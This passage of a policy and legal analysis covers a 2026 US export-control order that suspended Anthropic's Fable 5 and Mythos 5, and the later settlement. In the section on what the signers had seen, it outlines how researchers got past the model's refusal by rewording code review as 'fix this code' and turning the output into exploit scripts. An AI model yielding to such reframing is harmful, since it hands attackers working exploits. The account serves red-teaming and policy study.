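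Many people suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied it, and the administration's recent interest in using Mythos supports his denial. Hegseth added to the suspicion by posting that "every passing day proves" he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Personal irritation also seems to have mattered. "They screwed us," one official told Axios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude from Anthropic might be enough to end the dispute, although that would not show whether a model is safe to sell.

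### Obeying without suing

Anthropic obeyed the order and publicly objected to it the same night. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

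The company does not seem to have explained why it never sued, but it had good reasons not to. Lawyers doubted that export law covered online use of a model, but that law shields most decisions made under it from the ordinary court review that Anthropic was using against the Pentagon. Its quickest court victory in that dispute, the March injunction, had come 17 days after it sued. A lawsuit over Fable 5 would probably have taken at least as long as the negotiations, with less chance of success. Sacks had also publicly promised a way out, writing that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". And the company hoped to sell shares to the public as early as that year, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping US order* (2026). Investors would not have welcomed a long fight with an agency able to shut down its best product.

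Anthropic got its models back by settling, so no judge has decided whether the Commerce Department may issue such an order again.

The first formal talks took place at the department on Monday 15 June. Anthropic met researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office, and Lutnick joined part of the discussion remotely from the G7 summit in France. The meeting ended without an agreement, but the two sides then talked every day. Lutnick had addressed his first letter to Amodei, but he sent the next two to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer.

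### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8.

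The classifier also blocks more innocent coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic maintained throughout that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, so by its own account it made the product worse for honest programmers to stop something harmless. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. If it is accurate for the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department CAISI belongs to had to pull the model, although a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a serious gap.

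Beyond the repair, Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with help from its engineers. It has also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continues testing that Anthropic had done with the government for almost two years. The company has also opened a programme for security researchers outside government to report jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to monitor those reports around the clock.

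### The decisions of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply it without a licence to more than 100 listed US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

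Fable 5 stayed under the original order, so for four days a foreign engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, but not Fable 5. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model, since Anthropic knew its Mythos customers but could not know everyone who used Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists the commitments Lutnick relied on. Anthropic would look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, and the second condition is vague enough to cover almost anything.

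Lutnick wrote in a public post, quoted by GovCon Wire, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law requires a company to get such approval before releasing an AI model.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but most of the foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic was restoring it only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The company was still "coordinating" with officials about everyone else. Lutnick had lifted the legal restriction on Mythos 5, but the government still influenced who got access.

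In a letter of 3 August published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five US senators objected that the two sides had negotiated this settlement "outside of public view". They asked two questions that a court might have answered if Anthropic had sued: which law lets officials demand changes to a model by threatening export controls, and how an affected company can present evidence or appeal.

### Customers and foreign staff

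Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so some accounts of the damage are hard to believe. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals and financial firms that had built the model into their work. Few hospitals adopt new software in three days, though these organisations may have been trying it out.

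Security teams had more to lose, because they wanted the one ability that set these models apart. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes an open letter in which security and technology executives complained that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders". Nobody seems to have published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired as a result, so the size of the harm is unknown.

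The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models unless they had a green card. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that this applied wherever they worked. Many of Anthropic's staff were born abroad, and those the order covered could not lawfully use either model for the first two weeks, or Fable 5 for 18 days in total.

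### Allied governments

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt British people and companies. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. Another official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (report reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026).

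Whether giving Britain access would have been illogical depends on which of the government's reasons one accepts. Access for one more country would not have fixed a jailbreak that anyone could use, if that was the concern. But if the concern was Chinese and Russian military intelligence, as Lutnick wrote, a licence for British hospitals would have carried little risk, and export licences exist for such cases.

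British ministers concluded that Britain needed its own AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cyber defence. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he told reporters, "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but he thought it would be wrong not to diversify.

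The order also undercut the administration's programme for selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was evidently "no longer relevant to decision makers" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after 12 June. This is only weak evidence that customers switched, because share prices can rise for many reasons.

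So far, allies have complained more than they have acted. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. After the order was lifted, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Commission was still asking for Mythos through Project Glasswing. Its spokesman said EU law was "not up for negotiation", but the Commission had no comparable European model to use instead.

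Britain may also have lost pre-release access to Anthropic's models. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before launching that model on 1 September, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got early access. British officials suspect that Anthropic was following Washington's wishes, but the company has given no reason.

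## Whether export control law reaches people who use a model online

Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department left open the main legal question about the June order, which is whether Anthropic exports something when a server in the United States answers a question that someone in Berlin types into Fable 5. If it does, the department can require a licence first. If it doesn't, the order never lawfully applied to ordinary users, and Anthropic gave in to a threat that the government might not have been able to carry out.

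### The letter and the powers it cites

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in 2018 to control civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company usually checks its product and the destination against lists in the regulations to see whether it needs a licence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, even if the lists don't require a licence.

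Lutnick's letter to Amodei required a licence for any export, "including deemed export or deemed re-export, of the Mythos or Fable models", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* says the requirement covered sending the models out of the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another, passing them on within a foreign country, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Answering a user's question is not one of the covered activities unless it counts as sending or releasing the model.

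Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a rule about foreign military intelligence that dates from BIS's January 2021 regulation, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. Its current text is in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The rule lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in one of about ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The power to do this by private letter comes from section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA, printed in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*.

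The rule defines a "military-intelligence end use" as developing, making, operating or maintaining certain military equipment in support of a military intelligence service. Breaking into a bank's computers doesn't obviously qualify. But the rule also covers the risk of diversion to a military intelligence service itself, such as Russia's GRU, so the government would not have to identify any such equipment. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for finding that risk.

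The order's breadth is harder to justify. The rule names about ten countries, but Lutnick's letter covered the whole world. The government's best answer is that a ban limited to Russia would not keep out a GRU officer whose account appears to belong to somebody in Berlin. That is true, but the same argument applies to almost every online product, and accepting it would turn a rule about "specific exports" into a power to require a licence for all of them.

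The rule also requires BIS to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a shipment to Russian military intelligence but much less for a hospital in Leeds. The British requests for an exemption therefore faced a legal obstacle as well as a political one.

### What counts as an export

A model's weights easily fall within the EAR. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules apply to all items in the United States, including those on no control list. But this only lets BIS regulate an item's export, so the controls apply only if the company exports the weights.

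BIS's *Export* defines an export to include an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export. Its definition covers source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the version a computer runs.

A "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of something reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. "Technology" is narrower here than in ordinary English. *Technology Definitions*, from DTSA, a Pentagon office that deals with export controls, defines it as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. Examples include blueprints, formulae, manuals and "models". Mayer Brown traces the word "models" in that list back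 to at least 1996, so it is very unlikely to have been written with Claude in mind. Information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR.

The term "foreign person" excludes U.S. citizens, green card holders and what BIS's *Deemed Exports* calls "protected individuals", a group that includes many refugees. A deemed export to anyone else in the United States counts as an export to the country where they most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

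### Weights, answers and access

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. These controls would affect people very differently.

| Person | Control on the weights | Control on dangerous answers | Control on any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in Berlin | No effect, because the user never receives them | Covers an answer that contains controlled technology | Applies only if using the model counts as exporting it |
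| Foreign student in Boston, without a green card | No effect, for the same reason | Covers the same answers, as deemed exports | Applies only if using the model "releases" its technology |
| Foreign employee in San Francisco who handles the weights | Probably needs a licence | Covers the same answers, as deemed exports | Needs a licence for the weights anyway |
| US citizen in the United States | No effect | No effect until the citizen sends the answer abroad | No effect |

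Export law fits a model's weights best, because people can copy and move them. A company that copies the weights to a data centre in Europe to serve customers there has clearly exported them. But if the weights stay in the United States, controlling them affects hardly anyone except the company's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

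Even the engineers could argue that the deemed export rule doesn't cover their access to the weights. The rule leaves out object code, and weights resemble object code because they are numbers that a computer runs and that mean nothing to a human reader. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, concludes that access to weights probably does release technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together are the whole working model. That seems the better view, though no court has tested it.

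Export controls on a model's dangerous answers would reach users only when those answers contain controlled technology. Suppose a user in Berlin gets Fable 5 to write a working exploit. If that text is necessary for developing or using something controlled by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), such as software for cyberattacks, Anthropic has exported technology. Giving the same text to a foreign student in Boston would be a deemed export. A translated letter or a recipe would not be controlled in either case.

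This theory supports a duty to block certain answers, which Anthropic's classifiers are meant to do. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the classifiers fail so badly that no narrower measure would work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they do. Lutnick does not seem to have tried to show this in his letter. The letter named the models themselves, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

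That leaves a control on any use of the model, which is how Anthropic understood the order. When the Berlin user asks a question, the answer crosses the border, but the model does not. When the student in Boston asks one, nothing crosses the border, so the government has to argue that the student inspects or receives the model's technology by reading its replies, even though the student sees no weights, architecture or source code. The legal case for the order is therefore weakest for foreigners living in the United States, who were the reason Anthropic could not simply block foreign internet addresses.

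A US citizen needs no licence at home, because the EAR do not treat a transfer between two US persons inside the country as an export. The same citizen needs one on a business trip to Berlin, because Lutnick's letter covered every destination as well as every foreigner. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the order did not stop an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers. If an answer contained controlled technology, forwarding it abroad could break the ordinary export rules, but few people would realise they were exporting anything.

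A future order might separate these people more precisely. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, Anthropic could cut off the student while still serving the citizen, and far fewer American voters would notice.

### The case for the government's authority

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" and contrasted it with the Pentagon's "legally dubious" supply chain label. He wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he was judging the powers Lutnick had probably used, not how Lutnick had used them.

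BIS has used such letters before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters that required licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a first step towards a public rule. HSF Kramer says Nvidia received one in 2025. These precedents show that BIS can act privately and immediately, but they don't help determine whether using a model online counts as an "export", because a chip sold to China is physically shipped there.

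It also doesn't matter that a model is intangible. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the 1990s encryption lawsuits established that the government can control code. R Street goes too far when it argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, because Anthropic's login page was also a chokepoint, and the company closed it within hours.

The government's most interesting argument concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If a rival can rebuild much of Fable 5 from its answers, then selling the answers is a little like selling the model in pieces. Distillation also fits the worry about foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. But nearly all customers only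 want the answers, and BIS can hardly treat each of them as having taken a copy of the model.

BIS could also try to apply its December 2024 rule on software keys. If a company needs a licence to export a program, it needs the same licence to export a key that lets someone use the program. API credentials similarly let customers use Fable 5. But the letter, as reported, did not cite this rule, and the rule fits software that customers run on their own machines much better than it fits an online service.

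Loveless, writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed exports first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good reason for BIS to have emergency powers, but it assumes that there were deemed exports to stop.

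### The case that using a model is not exporting it

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026) that "There's no 'export' here to restrict." Gizmodo quotes him as saying that Lutnick's letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access at all. He also said that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products", and that an administration worried about dangerous models should ask Congress for a law.

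BIS's past guidance supports him. It told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the company transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the industry has widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website at the end of June. BIS can change its position, and an advisory opinion has less legal force than a regulation. But it would be harsh to threaten a company with prosecution for following advice the government was still publishing.

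The definitions come from a rule that BIS (2016) issued after years of this guidance. BIS explained in the rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology does not reveal it. The Harvard Law Review essay uses this against the distillation argument. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow, laborious copying doesn't matter there, it is hard to see why it should matter for a chatbot.

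In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. Such bills are only moderate evidence, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt, and a vote in 2026 cannot show what Congress meant in 2018. Still, until June 2026 the bureau, the industry and the House all seem to have understood that existing law did not give BIS this power.

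Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on the Biden administration's AI controls, was less categorical in an interview for *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), recorded before the letter became public. He thought there were probably ways to regulate API access, but found it unclear how the pieces fitted together. He also recalled that the Biden administration had usually exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rules because it worried about the effect on American business.

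The EAR exclude software and technology that a company has published without restriction. Anthropic let people outside the company use Fable 5 but not download it, which weakens the Harvard Law Review essay's suggestion that the model might qualify because it was so widely available. The exclusion would help a developer that published its weights. Oddly, a company may therefore need a licence if it keeps its weights private, but may not need one if it lets anyone download them, including the GRU.

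On balance, the government has good authority to control the export of model weights and an arguable case for controlling particular dangerous answers. Its claim to control all use of a hosted model is weak, and a judge who reached the question would probably have rejected it.

### Other ways to write the control

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights on the control list for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation", and has not enforced it. So when Lutnick wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later, he had no list entry to use. The rule would not have helped much with ordinary users anyway. McGuire says that after officials spent a year discussing it, the rule still covered only weights, not access to a running model.

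BIS could restrict some remote use by controlling hardware instead. For example, it could require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents computing power to Chinese companies. The licence would cover the shipment of the chips, so BIS would not have to treat the remote use as an export. It could not easily do the same for Fable 5, because nothing has to leave the United States for a customer in Berlin to use it.

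A narrower order against Anthropic might have avoided the need to prove that a model's answer is an export. ECRA lets the president control exports and also Americans' activities relating to foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS could probably use that second power to forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but could not use it to cut off a French engineer in Boston with no ties to such services.

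Mayer Brown suggests a more open method: BIS could publish an entry with technical thresholds under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that it wants to control while it decides how to classify them. Every developer would then know which models worry the government. This would not make hosted use an export either, but it would apply equally to Anthropic and its competitors.

### Twelve questions from the House

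On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they posed twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. The closest thing to a public reply came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (S&P Global, 2026).

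The four members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, because "is informed" letters don't follow the same process as licence applications. That may be true of letters under the military intelligence rule, but it doesn't address section 4817, which Lutnick also cited. To use that section's powers, he presumably had to follow its procedure. The government could avoid this problem by relying on the military intelligence rule alone, but it would then have to defend a worldwide ban under a rule about ten countries.

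They also asked for the tests behind the order and the names of those who ran them. Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As reported, he did not explain what the evaluation had found or how it connected a jailbreak to Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

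The members' most awkward questions for the government were about equal treatment. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. Hoefer explains that the answers matter because a government can control a model either for adding to what adversaries can already do or for having a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The first approach would rarely justify an order, and would probably not have justified this one if Anthropic's comparison tests are right. The second could cover almost every frontier model, but Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and it may be too late by the time officials can prove that a model is uniquely dangerous.

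ECRA gives some support to the first approach. Section 4813(a)(6) requires the department to set up a process for checking whether comparable foreign products are available in large enough quantities to make a control ineffective. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, so it is natural to ask this about Fable 5, but nobody seems to have asked Kessler.

The members' questions about when and how the department would restore access became less urgent when Lutnick lifted the order, but his letters did not really answer them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter of 30 June set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also settled nothing for other developers.

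When asked what would make the next company cooperate with the voluntary review in the June executive order, Kessler replied that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they skip that review. The military intelligence rule allows a licence requirement because of a risk of diversion to foreign spies. It does not mention companies that decline a voluntary review, and the executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A company that received a letter imposing a licence requirement after refusing a review could quote Kessler in court.

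### What a court could have decided

Anthropic would have been at a disadvantage in a lawsuit. In its San Francisco case it relied heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but most actions under ECRA are exempt from the APA's rules on public comment and court review. Anthropic therefore could not simply have argued that Lutnick gave inadequate reasons or ignored the fact that weaker models had found the same flaws.

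It could still have argued that he had no power to issue the order. Courts will hear such a claim even where the APA doesn't apply, but they rarely accept it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the company has to show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and broke a specific prohibition in a statute. An argument that BIS stretched the word "release" might be correct and still not meet that standard.

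ECRA does contain a prohibition that might apply. Section 4813(b) bars the Commerce Department from using the act to control exports that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) protects, including "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay says the EAR lack this limit, but section 4813(b) carries it over from IEEPA. In 2020 federal judges relied on the same protection when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok. An AI model's written answers look much like informational materials, but it is less clear that the protection covers text that a machine composes on request. The protection also has exceptions for some exports that the government already controls.

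The exemption would also have left constitutional claims available. Anthropic could have cited officials' remarks to argue that the order punished it for its quarrel with the Pentagon. It could also have argued that the government took away its right to sell a product without telling it why. The D.C. Circuit's August ruling in Hesai on advance notice would strengthen the second argument in a future case. The government would reply that a dangerous model on public sale is too urgent a problem for advance notice.

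Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the legal technology company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA, and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also raised the informational materials point.

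TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a further argument that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. This argument is unlikely to succeed by itself, because BIS can send an "is informed" letter about any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on a list. Legion made a stronger point when it stressed that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences", because a customer who sues the government over a supplier's decision has to show that the government caused it.

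Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion filed, and no ruling in the case appears to be public. Judges normally dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in effect. They make an exception when the same dispute is likely to affect the same party again and would always end too quickly for a court to decide it. Legion could point out that this order lasted 18 days and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it.

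## The security experts' open letter and the case for the order

While lawyers argued over whether the Commerce Department could issue the June order, many security professionals thought it was a mistake whether or not it was legal. On Sunday 14 June, two days after Anthropic switched the models off, a group of them published an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, at freefable.org. They asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future.

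Alex Stamos organised the letter. He was formerly Facebook's chief security officer and is now chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security startup.

### Who signed

The open letter had more than 40 signatories on Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* gives the number as 54. By Tuesday there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

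When the letter had 126 signatories, SC Media counted at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives among them. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, Zoom's security chief Sandra McLeod, and Abhishek Arya, a Google engineer who founded a project that tests open-source software for flaws. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, also signed. An unnamed official had cited that agency in support of the order, though Nguyen, as a former employee, would not necessarily know what it had found.

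### The argument and its conditions

The signers accepted that Mythos-class models, the family that includes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but wrote that the models are "not uniquely good" at it. In their view, Amazon's researchers had only got Fable 5 to review code for security problems, which is not an offensive ability. They said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same.

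They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably had better models it had not published. Attackers would so keep similar tools whatever the US government did, while defenders had just lost the best ones. If all of this is right, the order made Americans less secure "without any real risk to justify it".

The signers also set four conditions for any future regulation, which Hendrix (2026) read to Stamos in the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Officials should base the rules on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia; make them through a democratic process; enforce them openly and fairly, giving companies time to fix problems; and restrict no more than public safety requires. The order met few of these conditions, if any. Stamos said that when a Boeing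 plane is grounded, the company knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again, whereas Anthropic knew neither.

The people behind the letter disagreed about how much to regulate. AI Village, which runs public contests to break AI safeguards, helped draft it and wrote in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate their companies and technologies. Stamos doubted that rules for the underlying models would achieve much, because anyone can download open-weight ones. He was more interested in regulating consumer products, such as addictive chatbots and apps that make fake nude images. For now, though, he would accept written rules aimed at a model's ability to build complete, working exploit chains. That standard is clearer than the government's, but it would cover Mythos 5, one of the two models he wanted back, because Mythos 5 can build such chains.

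### What the signers had seen

Hardly any of the signers had read Amazon's paper. Katie Moussouris had, because Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She explained that her colleagues had signed because they were convinced that nothing in it could justify the damage to cyber defence.

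The experts' confidence is understandable, since they used these models every day, but it isn't evidence about what Amazon found. For that, they relied on Anthropic's statement of 12 June. Anthropic's later tests of other models supported them, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and no outside group seems to have published a replication.

According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

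Stamos called the same output a "proof of concept", meaning code that demonstrates a flaw. The two descriptions are compatible because the usual way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. The same script therefore shows how to attack an unrepaired system. Moussouris is right that defenders need such scripts constantly, but attackers can use them too, as Stamos acknowledged to Axios.

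Her judgement also deserves weight because she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and spent years helping to renegotiate an earlier export control. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, agreed controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they accidentally covered people warning each other about vulnerabilities. According to Axios, the administration responded to Anthropic's use of an outside expert, apparently Moussouris, by calling the expert a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she described the paper accurately.

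### How far ahead the models were

Separating the ability to find a flaw from the ability to exploit it helps in checking the claim that these models are "not uniquely good". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the order, makes this distinction for all the public evidence the research group could find. Most of that evidence concerns Mythos Preview, the April model, which Mythos 5 modestly improved on.

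Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is rough, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Some people had thought the two models were level because they relied on tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the top.

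Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar gap in May. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. The Decoder and Epoch AI report results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 that also suggest such a gap.

| Test | Task | Mythos-class model | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
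| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a company network | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Complete an attack on a second network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | All other models: 0 of 10 | Epoch AI |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Mythos 5: 78% | Opus 4.8: 40% | The Decoder |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out cyber tasks from start to finish | Mythos 5: 36.7% | Opus 4.8: 16.6% | Epoch AI |

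These results show that Mythos was considerably better at attacking than the models the signers named. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, though, so it may not be able to break into a well-run bank.

The evidence on finding flaws is much more favourable to the signers. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations rose in May to 262 per cent above their 2025 level. Mythos Preview may have caused the rise, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. Curl's maintainers had already run several other AI tools on their very widely used and heavily checked program. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

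So the signers were roughly right about how well AI finds flaws but wrong about how well it exploits them. They also wrote that AI had been "generating working exploits at superhuman levels since last year", but Anthropic tests cited by Epoch AI suggest otherwise, since models before Mythos Preview could rarely write an exploit that lets an attacker run any code they like. Stamos was more careful two days after publishing the letter, when he told Hendrix that Mythos is "probably the best model for bug finding". He also said it does "really well" at writing working exploits, though he thought Anthropic had oversold it.

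The claim that China is "only months behind" was accurate, but it also needs qualifying. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026. Those Claude models came before the big jump in April, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

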